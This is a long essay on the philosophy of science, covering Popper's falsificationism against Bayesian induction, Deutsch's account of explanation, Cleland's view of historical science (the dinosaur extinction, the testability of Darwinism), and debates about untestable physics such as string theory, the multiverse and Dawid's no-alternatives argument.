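Another of Popper's arguments is simpler and has held up better. If two theories both entail the evidence, Bayes' theorem multiplies both priors by the same number, 1/P(*e*), so the ratio between them does not change. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, compares "all swans are white" with "all swans are violet, except in Austria, where they are white". Suppose their priors are 0.2 and 0.001, and the prior probability of finding only white swans in Austria is 0.4. Finding only white swans there raises the theories' probabilities to 0.5 and 0.0025, so the first is still 200 times as probable as the second.

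In *Realism and the Aim of Science* Popper called this result "shattering", because favourable evidence leaves the order of such theories unchanged. The result holds even if neither theory entails the evidence, as long as both make it equally probable. Popper's main example was Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation on the evidence available in 1917. That was an odd choice, because Einstein had already explained Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory had not. But Popper also argued that any theory has some rival that a given body of evidence cannot distinguish from it, and the swan example shows how to construct one.

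Bayesians concede all of this, which is why the woman on the tenth floor had to rely on her prior to choose the lift. They also cannot be neutral between such rivals. "All emeralds are green" has infinitely many competitors like "all emeralds are grue", one for each date on which the colour might change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* points out, these hypotheses exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. If they all have the same prior, it must be zero or infinitesimal. A Bayesian who wants to learn that emeralds are green has to favour some hypotheses from the start, for instance by giving 1/2 to "green", 1/4 to the first competitor, 1/8 to the next, and so on.

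Jeffreys thought that simpler laws should have higher prior probabilities. Popper objected that "planets move in circles" is simpler than "planets move in ellipses" but cannot be more probable, because every circle is an ellipse. Comparing circles with ellipses that are not circles answers this objection, because the rules of probability allow either hypothesis to be more probable. But those rules do not require anyone to prefer the simpler law, and a person who grew up with the word "grue" might disagree about which law is simpler.

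Masrani's conclusion that probabilistic induction is impossible is too strong, because the result applies only to theories that make the evidence equally probable. Observing white swans in Austria refutes the theory that all swans are violet and lowers the probability that half of all swans are black. Observing a single swan in Denmark would decide between Masrani's two theories. Although the ratio did not change, the probability that all swans are white rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

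Popper's own method does no better with the two swan theories, for the reason Salmon gave about predictions. Popper could reject the violet theory as ad hoc, but he denied that being ad hoc makes it less probable. A Bayesian who gives the theory a low prior, by contrast, thinks it is probably false.

### Deutsch on explanation

The British physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, argues that the quantity science tries to maximise is not a probability. His *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* attacks the view that science aims to raise our credence (degree of belief) in true theories, where credences obey the rules of probability. He considers the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Its negation, that fusion does not power the sun, explains nothing. So if the theory has an amount *q* of whatever science tries to maximise, its negation has none. But if *q*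 were a probability, the negation would have 1 − *q*.

Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain a great deal of understanding. Physicists also expect to replace their best theories eventually. If they therefore believe that these theories are false, their deepest knowledge is still in the theories and not in their negations. Deutsch concludes that science aims at explanatory power. He develops a version of Popper's method without credences in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2016).

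Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* gives the example of a conjuring trick. "It is magic" is a bad explanation because it would fit any trick equally well. "The conjurer did something" is true but gives the audience almost no information.

Deutsch's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks scientists want only high credence, but Bayesians need not think that. A credence of 0.9 in the fusion theory and 0.1 in its negation is an opinion about which is true, not a claim that the negation is one-ninth as good an explanation. Levi's rule already rewards informative claims, and a Bayesian could value explanatory power in the same way.

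The point about false theories is harder to answer. A Bayesian can give a high probability to a weaker claim, such as that relativity predicts the orbits of planets very accurately. But that claim leaves out the explanation, which was what Deutsch valued. A weaker claim that keeps some of the explanation is better. For instance, the claim that fusion produces nearly all the sun's heat could survive large changes in nuclear physics. The equivalent for a theory like relativity is less clear, because its successor might describe space and time in completely different terms.

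Bayesians can also account for part of what Deutsch means by "hard to vary". In Costa's calculation, the Vulcan hypothesis lost support because it was easy to vary. But being hard to vary does not make an explanation true. Prout's hypothesis left little room for adjustment, but chemists still had to measure chlorine's atomic weight to decide whether to believe it.

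## Evolution and the deep past

Chemists could test Prout's hypothesis by measuring chlorine's atomic weight again, but nobody can repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1999 Henry Gee, an editor of *Nature*, wrote that hypotheses about the remote past "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the American philosopher Carol Cleland argues instead that people who study the past have their own method, which is as good as experiment.

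Popper did not share Gee's view either. He required only that a claim conflict with some possible observation, and a claim about a single past event can do that. Dolbeault (2024) points out in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* that Popper, in a 1980 letter to *New Scientist*, accepted palaeontology and the history of life on Earth as sciences. His earlier doubts were about natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how that history came about.

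### Popper on natural selection

In his 1974 autobiography, later republished as *Unended Quest*, Popper called Darwinism "not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research programme". He meant a framework that helps scientists see which problems matter and what a solution would look like. For example, it helps them explain how bacteria become resistant to penicillin. Popper also preferred Darwinism to its rivals, because people who explain evolution by God or a vital force bring in a special cause just for that purpose.

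Popper reached this verdict partly because the theory seemed circular. According to the theory, organisms survive because they are well adapted to their surroundings. If biologists judge how well adapted organisms are by whether they survive, the theory amounts to the claim that survivors survive. Popper called the theory "almost tautological".

Popper also thought Darwinism ruled out very little. Suppose explorers found exactly three species of bacteria on Mars and no other life. A Darwinian would explain that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and would say the same if there were one species or none. The one real prediction Popper could find was that evolution is gradual, but followers of Lamarck could predict that too.

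Biologists can avoid the circularity if they judge a moth's adaptation by its camouflage rather than by its survival. They can predict that dark moths will survive better than pale ones on soot-blackened trees, because birds will find them harder to see, and then release both kinds and count how many are left. This prediction could fail, since the pale moths might do better. But if it did, biologists would only conclude that birds had not caused the change in these moths. They would keep the general theory, so Popper's second complaint is harder to answer.

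Popper withdrew his verdict in *Natural Selection and the Emergence of Mind* (1978). He wrote, "I have changed my mind about the testability and logical status" of the theory, and called this a recantation. He now thought that a strict version of the theory, on which natural selection explains all of evolution, was testable and false. Sexual selection refutes it, since a peacock's tail attracts mates but does nothing to help him survive. Dolbeault considers this only a partial withdrawal. Biologists today count sexual selection as a kind of natural selection, and Popper never said that this broader theory was easy to test. Dolbeault seems right about Popper, but the point matters less to biologists, who mostly test whether selection explains a particular trait.

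Popper had never denied that species evolved, but people kept using his original remark after he recanted it. Brush recalls in *Popper and Evolution* that Popper's philosophy played a small but significant part in the creationism controversy of the early 1980s, and that opponents of evolution still relied on it a decade later.

### Looking for a smoking gun

On Cleland's account, historical scientists start with several possible causes of something puzzling. Then they look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one of these causes explains better than the others.

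They can expect to find one because most events leave far more traces than anyone needs to identify the event. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. A volcanic eruption leaves ash, pumice and lava, and a geologist can infer the eruption from a small part of this debris. Predicting the next eruption is much harder because it depends on many conditions, and geologists do not know all of them. Similarly, a murderer could have prevented all the traces of his crime by not firing the gun, but once he has fired it, he has to remove every footprint, fingerprint and flake of skin separately to escape detection.

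Cleland (2011) bases the asymmetry on physics in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*. By the second law of thermodynamics, volcanoes never take back their ash and restore the landscape, and waves of every kind spread outwards from their source.

Derek Turner objected in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that an event can leave many traces but none that distinguish between rival accounts of it. He gave the colours of dinosaurs as something palaeontologists would never discover. But in 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues found pigment granules in a fossil bird feather that showed it had been banded, which suggested that the colouring of feathered dinosaurs might also be recoverable. Turner chose a poor example, but his general point still holds. Cleland accepts that traces fade and that some may disappear, so the asymmetry makes a smoking gun likely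 but not certain.

### What killed the dinosaurs

Cleland's main example is the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, about 66 million years ago. Before 1980 palaeontologists had considered disease, climate change, a nearby supernova, volcanic eruptions and a meteorite, and most suspected that nobody would ever know the cause. A thin layer of clay marks the time of the extinction in rocks around the world. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to find out how long the clay had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives at a steady rate in meteorite dust. They expected a small amount and found 30 times as much as in the limestone on either side.

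Nobody had predicted this. A large meteorite would explain it, but so might the enormous volcanic eruptions in India at about the right time, because volcanoes bring up material from deep in the Earth, where iridium is more plentiful. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that the clay also contained shocked quartz, grains with criss-crossing fractures that form only under enormous pressure. Geologists had found such grains only in meteor craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. Anyone who believed in the impact could therefore have predicted the shocked quartz, and its discovery persuaded most scientists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had struck the Earth.

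They still had to show that the impact caused the extinction. Peter Ward predicted that ammonites, shelled relatives of squid, had lived right up to the impact. On the Spanish coast the last ones he could find were 10 metres below the clay, so they seemed to have died out thousands of years before the impact. A short way up the coast, in France, he found them right up to the clay and none above it. Botanists found flowering-plant pollen up to the same level, then a mass of spores from ferns, which are among the first plants to grow back after a disaster.

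An impact that size should also have left a crater. Geologists eventually identified one about 200 kilometres across at Chicxulub, on the coast of Mexico, under a kilometre of younger rock. Cleland says the crater was not pivotal, though people often describe it that way. The meteorite was more likely to land in the ocean, where movements of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed the crater, so geologists would have kept the hypothesis even if nobody had found one.

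Researchers are still learning from these traces. *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring* concludes that the meteorite hit during the northern spring, based on yearly growth cycles in the bones of fish that died on the day of the impact. Desch, Jackson and colleagues (2022) argue in *The breakup of a long-period comet is not a likely match* that the total mass of iridium in the layer favours an asteroid over a comet.

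### Whether historical scientists make predictions

Cleland concludes that predictions matter much less than explanations in historical science. Even today, nobody could deduce a layer of iridium from a meteorite impact, because some meteorites contain little iridium and later geological processes can scatter it. Ward's prediction meant only that ammonites would turn up just below the clay somewhere on Earth. She says his French fossils would have been equally good evidence if he had found them by accident.

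A failed prediction is not strong evidence against a hypothesis either. According to the snowball Earth hypothesis, ice covered the whole planet several times more than 550 million years ago. Some geologists inferred that rain and rivers would have stopped, so no sediment should have formed. In 2002, researchers in Oman reported layers of sediment from one of these periods. Supporters kept the hypothesis, and some now think the freezes were shorter and the water cycle slowed without stopping. Popper would ask whether this revision makes the hypothesis easier to test. It seems to, because geologists can look for the warm intervals it implies between freezes.

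Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, replies that even a vague prediction counts as a prediction. Nobody could have designed the impact hypothesis to fit ammonites that Ward had not yet found. He also notes that some research does not depend on a smoking gun. For instance, animals tend to be smaller after mass extinctions, a pattern that palaeontologists can see only by comparing many fossils.

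A follower of Popper can also treat traces as refutations. If eruptions do not produce shocked quartz, then the quartz in the clay refutes the hypothesis that eruptions alone explain the clay, and leaves the impact hypothesis unrefuted. This account fits the choice between volcanoes and a meteorite well, but the quartz does not refute the disease hypothesis, because an epidemic could have killed the dinosaurs shortly before the meteorite arrived. Cleland says scientists never refuted the disease hypothesis and simply stopped talking about it. A falsificationist has trouble explaining why that was reasonable.

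### Norton on the evidence for evolution

Norton argues that biologists support evolution by induction and have little need for Popper's method. He counts only seven uses of the word "prediction" in the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), and in at least one of them Darwin says a prediction is impossible. Darwin begins with an analogy to pigeon breeders, who change their birds by choosing which ones reproduce. He infers that nature can change species in a similar way, because some animals survive and others do not.

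The rest of the book is mainly what philosophers now call an inference to the best explanation. Darwin goes through a huge number of facts about living things and argues that his theory explains them better than any other. He writes that "it can hardly be supposed that a false theory would explain" them so well, and adds that physicists had accepted the wave theory of light for the same kind of reason.

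Norton finds the same pattern in *Science, Evolution, and Creationism* (2008), the US National Academy of Sciences' defense of teaching evolution. The book opens with a successful prediction, which Norton considers a concession to critics who had learned about falsifiability from Popper. But the chapter on evidence argues from fossils, anatomy and DNA to conclusions about evolution. The word "prediction" appears only once in that argument, in connection with the big bang. The Academy also says that "scientists no longer question whether biological evolution has occurred", a stronger claim than Popper would have made about any theory.

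This is good evidence about how biologists argue, but counting words proves less than Norton suggests. A fossil can contradict a hypothesis even if no one calls it a test, and the same chapter says that biologists can test hypotheses by examining the fossil record.

Norton also imagines archaeologists who record everything at a site before builders level it. They can infer what the inhabitants ate from charred bones, but they cannot predict anything they will find there, so he says that Popper's criterion would exclude their theory from science. This seems too harsh, because "The inhabitants ate no meat" conflicts with a possible report of charred and butchered bones, and that is enough to make it falsifiable. But the example creates a problem for Popper's idea of corroboration, which requires a genuine attempt to refute the theory. If the archaeologists thought of the theory only after they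 had seen all the evidence, it is hard to say when they made that attempt.

### Local facts instead of a general rule

Darwin's analogy is good, but many analogies are bad, and philosophers have tried to find a rule that separates the two. Norton thinks there is no such rule. On his material theory of induction, each inductive inference depends on facts about its own subject. Darwin's inference is sound because pigeons and other animals have heritable traits, and because both breeders and natural conditions can affect which animals survive to pass them on.

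A critic of Darwin could have used the same pigeons to draw an opposite analogy, since breeders have produced many kinds but every one of them is still a pigeon. To choose between the two analogies, biologists need facts about heredity and about how much time nature has had. The theory explains this need for facts, which a general rule would miss.

Norton claims that this also dissolves Hume's problem. Popper's regress began with a universal principle of induction, so if there is no such principle, the regress cannot start. The facts that support each inference need evidence of their own, but in a mature science they have it. Biologists know that traits are heritable because they have observed many generations of animals, and they can justify generalising from those animals to others. Norton describes the result as a tangled network in which every claim has support from others and none is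 foundational.

Norton is right that Popper's version of the argument no longer applies as Popper stated it. But the trilemma doesn't depend on a universal principle, and Norton's network seems to be a sophisticated form of circular reasoning. Like the beliefs in the coherentists' web, its parts could support one another and still be false.

The difficulty is clearest if we imagine that the laws of nature change at midnight and traits stop being heritable. Biologists can answer that heredity depends on DNA and that nothing is about to change how DNA works, but this is also a claim about tomorrow. Norton therefore describes how scientists use induction better than Russell or Reichenbach did, but he gives a doubter no reason to trust the network as a whole.

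### Tests that evolution could have failed

Popper's followers can point out that biologists have made some risky predictions. The Academy's book opens with one that led to the discovery of *Tiktaalik*, a fish with some features of land animals. Palaeontologists already had fossils of fish with fleshy fins from about 385 million years ago and of animals with limbs from about 365 million years ago, so Neil Shubin and his colleagues searched rocks about 375 million years old in the Canadian Arctic. In 2004, after several expeditions, they found an animal with gills, scales, a flat head on a movable neck, and wrist-like bones inside its fins.

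Finding *Tiktaalik* was an impressive success, but the search was a less severe test than it looks. If Shubin's team had found nothing, they could have blamed gaps in the fossil record, as Darwin did when critics asked for transitional forms. In 2010 other palaeontologists described what appear to be the footprints of four-legged animals in Polish rocks about 390 million years old. If they are right, animals with limbs existed long before *Tiktaalik*, and Shubin's team succeeded even though one of the premises behind their choice of rocks was false.

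A fossil in rock of the wrong age would be a harder test. Rabbits in rocks older than the first fish would conflict with almost everything biologists believe about the history of life. The Polish footprints were a mild case, and palaeontologists responded by dating the origin of limbs earlier. Popper's rules allow this change because the new date implies that there are older fossils of such animals still to be found.

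Molecular biology supplies better tests, because gaps in the fossil record can't excuse a failure. If species share ancestors, the family trees biologists infer from different proteins should agree. In 1982 David Penny and colleagues tested this with five proteins from 11 species, partly in answer to Popper's claim that evolution was untestable. There are 34,459,425 possible trees for 11 species, so unrelated proteins would hardly ever give similar trees by chance, but the five proteins gave very similar ones.

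Cleland describes a similar result for life as a whole. All known organisms build their proteins from about the same 20 amino acids, although more than a hundred exist in nature. They also use nearly the same genetic code, when others would work. Biologists had not expected this. Cleland sees it as a puzzling coincidence that a common ancestor explains. A Popperian would say that biologists might have found organisms with unrelated codes, which would have refuted the claim that all life has one ancestor.

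Both descriptions need care, because species do not always inherit their similarities from a common ancestor. Bats, birds and insects all have wings, but their last common ancestor had none. Wings are useful to all three because they allow flight, whereas one workable genetic code is not obviously more useful than another, so a shared code is much better evidence of common ancestry than shared wings are.

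### The same evidence in Bayesian terms

Turner suggests that a smoking gun is evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. This removes Cleland's worry about deduction, because an impact can make iridium probable without implying it.

Suppose a palaeontologist in 1979 thinks there is one chance in ten that a meteorite caused the extinction, and that half of all giant impacts would leave a detectable layer of iridium. Meteorites that large hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If fossils date the extinction only to within 100,000 years, there is about one chance in 1,000 that a meteorite hit in that period by coincidence, and about one in 2,000 that it both hit then and left detectable iridium. The other figures in this table are guesses.

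| Cause of the extinction | Prior | Probability of iridium | After the iridium | Probability of shocked quartz, given the iridium | After the quartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, climate or similar | 0.70 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Eruptions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Meteorite | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.5 | 0.989 |

The calculation shows why scientists could stop discussing disease without having refuted it. An epidemic remains possible, but it now requires an unlikely coincidence. The quartz is strong evidence against eruptions, but it would be there whether the meteorite killed the dinosaurs or just arrived during an epidemic. Palaeontologists needed fossils like Ward's to tell those two cases apart. If they can show that the extinction happened within 1,000 years of the impact, the coincidence becomes 100 times less probable.

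A Bayesian can also explain why finding the crater was useful but not essential. Suppose a geologist is 95 per cent sure that a giant meteorite struck. If it did, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of finding its crater. If it did not, she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of finding a crater of the right size and age. Finding one raises her confidence to 99.98 per cent, while a fruitless search would lower it only to about 93 per cent. Popper's method, which is built around failed predictions, has no good way to describe a search that could strongly support a hypothesis but only slightly weaken it.

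The priors are also less arbitrary here than for theories of gravity, because geologists can count craters to work out how often large meteorites hit the Earth. Popper would object that applying that rate to a period nobody observed is itself an induction. He would be right, and geologists also rely on induction when they use radioactive decay rates to date the clay.

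## Physics beyond the reach of experiment

Physicists have worked on string theory for decades without any observation that tests its central claims. According to the theory, the particles that physicists usually treat as points are tiny vibrating strings, and space has extra dimensions curled up too tightly for anyone to detect. It appeals to physicists mainly because it would describe gravity and the other forces of nature together.

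Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strings from Almost Nothing* that, according to string theory, particles that collide with enough energy should briefly form a specific series of heavier particles with increasing spin. But these may appear only near the Planck scale, about a million billion times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) explains that nobody yet knows the theory's fundamental equations, so nobody can derive observable predictions directly from its basic principles.

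The multiverse, by contrast, is out of reach because we can see only the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. In a multiverse theory, distant regions have different particles, forces and constants of nature. In the most popular version, eternal inflation, most of space keeps expanding extremely fast while bubbles of more slowly expanding space form inside it, and we live in one of them. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of sets of physical laws, and different sets could hold in different bubbles.

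### Ellis and Silk against Carroll

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, published in *Nature*, Ellis and Silk (2014) protested that some physicists thought an elegant theory did not need testing. They wanted supporters of any theory to explain what evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, they wrote, "it is not a scientific theory". String theorists, for instance, expect every known particle to have a heavier partner. The LHC has found none, but supporters can always reply that the partners are too heavy for it to produce. Ellis and Silk also listed elegant ideas that turned out to be wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices. They suggested that journals might classify untestable cosmology as mathematics.

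The physicist Sean Carroll (2018) thinks the demand that theories be falsifiable misdescribes how scientists judge them. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, he keeps two parts of Popper's idea, that a theory should make definite claims about the world and that scientists should judge it by how well it accounts for what they observe. The multiverse can meet both conditions, because regions nobody can see may help explain the one we live in.

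Carroll's example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, which is about 10<sup>120</sup> times smaller than quantum theory would suggest. In 1987 Steven Weinberg argued that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers should find a small value that is not zero. If it were much larger, galaxies would never form and nobody would exist to measure it, but nothing would make it exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which a small positive constant explains. Carroll describes how the discovery should have changed physicists' opinions but gives no figures, so the figures below are invented.

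| Explanation of the constant | Prior | Probability of a small non-zero value | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown mechanism makes it exactly zero | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| An unknown mechanism makes it small | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| It is small by luck | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| It varies across a multiverse | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

Ellis and Silk go too far when they object that people could give the multiverse explanation whatever astronomers observed, because on Weinberg's argument a cosmological constant of exactly zero would have been a surprise. But the 0.5 for the multiverse is hard to defend. To calculate it, physicists need to know how common each value is among what may be infinitely many regions, and they have proposed several incompatible ways of counting. The observation also leaves the multiverse four times as probable as luck, as it was before, so the case against luck depends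 on the priors. Carroll accepts that indirect evidence of this kind may never settle the question, and that a century from now our credence in the multiverse could still be between 0.2 and 0.8.

*Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) defends the multiverse differently, by treating it as a prediction of theories that experiments could falsify. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the insides of black holes, which nobody outside can observe, because the theory has passed tests elsewhere. This is a good argument for any multiverse that follows from a well-tested theory, but string theory has not passed such tests.

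### Degrees of untestability

People call a theory untestable for several reasons, which Carroll separates into levels.

| Obstacle to testing | Example |
|---|---|
| No conceivable observation conflicts with the theory | Freud's theory, in Popper's opinion |
| We can imagine the observation but could never make it | Regions too far away for us to see |
| The laws of physics allow the test, but it is hopelessly impractical | An accelerator the size of the galaxy |
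| Tests can rule out only some versions of the theory | Eternal inflation with frequent collisions between bubbles |
| None | General relativity and the bending of light |

Cosmologists have looked for the circular marks that a collision with another bubble universe would leave in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. They ruled out some versions of eternal inflation, but if collisions are rare enough, there will be no marks to find. Obstacles to testing can also be temporary. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect them until 2015.

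Popper's logical criterion of falsifiability excludes only theories in the first row. Carroll thinks this is the important distinction, since a theory in any other row might be true. Ellis and Silk require evidence that people could actually obtain, which is more than Popper's definition demands. Their requirement is closer to his views on method, because a theory that nobody can test will never be corroborated, even if it is falsifiable.

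### A particle that could refute string theory

*How to falsify string theory at a collider* (Baumgart, Christeas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test at energies far below the Planck energy. Particles subject to the weak nuclear force come in groups, and the force can turn members of a group into one another. The electron and its neutrino, for example, form a group of two. No known string model that reproduces the familiar particles also contains a group of five, or 5-plet. In the simplest models, a particle is a string with two ends, and each end can carry one label for the weak force, but a 5-plet needs four labels. Theorists can build larger groups in more contrived ways, but these come with lighter particles from smaller groups. Finding a 5-plet on its own would contradict every known version of string theory.

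A charged member of a 5-plet would typically travel about two centimetres before decaying into a neutral particle that the detector cannot register, so its track would stop there. Baumgart and colleagues reanalysed a search for such tracks at the LHC. The experimenters had expected about three false alarms and found three events. A lone 5-plet must therefore be heavier than about 675 GeV, more than five times the mass of the Higgs boson. If 5-plets make up dark matter, as some physicists have suggested, the simplest calculation gives a mass of 14,000 GeV, which is too heavy for the LHC to produce. The team hopes that experiments with dark matter detectors and future colliders will cover much of the remaining range.

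Popper wanted scientists to take this kind of risk, but finding a lone 5-plet would not yet strictly refute string theory. Baumgart and colleagues conjecture from the models built so far that string theory forbids one, but they have not proved it. If one turned up, string theorists could look for a new model that contains it, though by Popper's rule they would have to show that the new model made the theory more testable. Continued failure to find a 5-plet would barely support string theory. Suppose that, if string theory were false, there would be a 1 in 100 chance of finding one. Not finding one would then multiply the odds on string theory by only about 1.01.

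### Trust without data

Many string theorists are confident in the theory anyway. The philosopher and physicist Richard Dawid thinks that this can be rational, and has identified three grounds for it:

- Physicists have looked hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- Earlier theories in the same research tradition, which physicists trusted for similar reasons, later passed experimental tests.
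- The theory explains things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed string theory to describe the strong nuclear force, and then found that it contained a particle with the properties needed to carry gravity.

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, calls this non-empirical confirmation because the theory itself does not predict the evidence. He means confirmation in the Bayesian sense, but the evidence raises the probability that the theory is viable rather than true. A viable theory agrees with all the data people could collect within some range, such as up to a certain energy.

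Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that the first ground can work. Let T be the claim that a theory will agree with all observations, and F the fact that scientists have searched for alternatives and found none. An alternative must meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. The proof assumes that:

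1. If we knew how many alternatives there are, F would tell us nothing more about T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the search fails, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. A larger number of alternatives never makes T more likely.
5. We are unsure how many alternatives there are. For at least two numbers we consider possible, the smaller makes both T and F more likely than the larger does.

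For any two possible numbers of alternatives, *i* and a larger number *k*, we can calculate

P(*i*) × P(*k*) × [P(T|*i*) − P(T|*k*)] × [P(F|*i*) − P(F|*k*)]

The sum of these products over all such pairs is P(T and F) − P(T)P(F). By assumptions 3 and 4, no product is negative, and by assumption 5 at least one is positive. The sum is therefore positive, so P(T|F) is greater than P(T), which means that failing to find alternatives makes the theory more probable.

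Suppose there is either one alternative or nine, and that physicists are equally likely to have hit on any of the possible theories first.

| Alternatives | Prior | Probability that the theory is viable | Probability that the search fails | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Before the search, the probability that the theory is viable is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. After the search fails, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

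### What the failed search depends on

The example left out the possibility that the problem is currently too hard for anyone to find an alternative, however many exist. Suppose the probability of this is 0.5. The search then fails with probability 0.9 if there is one alternative and 0.6 if there are nine. After a failed search, the theory's probability rises only from 0.18 to 0.21, while the probability that the problem is too hard rises from 0.50 to 0.76. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may mainly show that the problem is beyond current science.

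The theorem also assumes that the difficulty of a problem has no direct effect on whether the theory is viable. This is doubtful, because physicists who find a problem too hard to think of alternatives may also have got their one solution wrong. If the theory were only a fifth as likely to be viable when the problem is too hard, the failed search for alternatives would lower its probability from 0.108 to 0.100. The theorem is valid, but it does not apply in such a case.

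The search must also be likely to find alternatives if there are many. If nearly every young theorist works on string theory because that is where the jobs are, the search may fail however many alternatives there are. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, similarly argues that the likelihood of unseen rivals depends on social and historical factors, including how scientific communities are organised. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, says that his approach gives physicists a reason to pursue rival programmes, not to suppress them. This fits his approach, since a failure to find rivals means little unless people have seriously looked for them.

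A sceptic who is certain that a theory has infinitely many alternatives will not become more confident in it when a search fails to find one. Dawid and colleagues call this certainty dogmatic, and extend their proof to anyone who merely thinks it possible that there are infinitely many. They limit the number by not counting theories that differ only in a detail, such as the exact value of a constant. But consider a version of string theory whose laws change at midnight tonight. If it counts as an alternative, so does a version for every later midnight, and there are infinitely many alternatives. If it counts as the same theory, then confidence in string theory gives us no reason to expect today's laws to hold tomorrow.

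The size of the effect depends on the priors. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the argument has little force unless someone chooses implausible priors for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that suitable priors are plausible in a field with a record of success. For example, particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades, partly because they knew of no alternative, and the LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012. If such successes raised the prior for a single alternative from 0.2 to 0.6, the theory would start at 0.34 and rise to 0.38 after the failed search, allowing for difficulty as before, so nearly all the trust would come from the track record.

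It is unclear how well that record applies to string theory. Experimenters could test the Higgs mechanism at energies not far above those they had already explored, but they cannot test strings at such energies. Ellis and Silk could also add failures to the record, such as SU(5), a theory that elegantly unified three of the forces but that experiments refuted. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) raises a similar doubt about naturalness, the expectation that a good theory should not need finely tuned constants. The paper accepts that naturalness has had real successes but argues that they do not justify continued trust in it.

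However, Dawid's argument does not support every untested idea. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) considers superdeterminism, the idea that hidden causes fix both the properties of particles and physicists' choices of what to measure. Supporters of superdeterminism could try to argue that it has no alternative, but the paper concludes that they are nowhere near being able to make that argument.

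### Proving that there are no alternatives

Some physicists have tried to prove that string theory has no alternatives, rather than infer this from a failure to find any. Cheung and colleagues study scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to bounce off one another in a given way. They start from general principles, such as that probabilities must add up to 1, and show that at high energies certain quantities in these formulas must be zero at particular points. They then assume that the amplitudes shrink faster than any power of the energy and that the only zeros are the ones consistency requires. Only two formulas meet all these conditions, and string theorists have known both since around 1970.

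This is much better evidence than a failed search, because within its assumptions it covers theories nobody has thought of. But the assumption about high energies excludes ordinary quantum field theories from the start. Cheung and colleagues call the assumption about zeros their least conservative, but they can relax it somewhat. The calculation is also a first approximation that leaves out some quantum effects. As with the premise about Salmon's licorice balls, the uncertainty now lies in the assumptions, which physicists can at least examine one by one. Work of this kind has continued, and *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) cites several papers from the same year on the uniqueness of string amplitudes.

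### Testing many worlds without probabilities

Ellis and Silk also objected to the many-worlds version of quantum theory, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. In this theory, every possible result of a quantum measurement happens, and a different copy of the observer sees each one. Critics such as the physicist Adrian Kent say this makes the theory untestable, since no result can contradict a theory in which all results occur.

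In his 2016 paper, Deutsch answers without assigning probabilities to theories. He says that scientists test explanations, and that a result can count against an explanation without contradicting it. Suppose that according to one theory an experiment always gives result A, while according to another every possible result happens. If observers see B, that counts against the first theory. If they see A every time, that does not contradict the second theory, but the second theory does not explain why they never see anything else. The first theory does, so they should tentatively reject the second. Without a rival that explains the regularity, they would have only an unsolved problem.

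So even a theory on which everything happens can fail a test. Deutsch argues that many-worlds theory is more testable than that, because it also implies what people should expect. He relies on a proof, which he and the philosopher David Wallace developed, that someone who accepts many-worlds theory should bet on quantum experiments exactly as if the usual quantum probabilities applied. The proof starts from rules of rational choice that do not mention probability.

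Suppose two gamblers both accept many-worlds theory but disagree about the laws governing a certain particle. One calculates that she should bet as if result A had a probability of 0.9, and the other that he should bet as if it had a probability of 0.5. He therefore sells her a $70 ticket on each of 100 runs of the experiment, and each ticket pays $100 if A occurs. A occurs 88 times. He expected to make about $2,000 but loses $1,800, so his law has a problem that hers does not. An experimenter can then tentatively reject his law, as in an ordinary statistical test.

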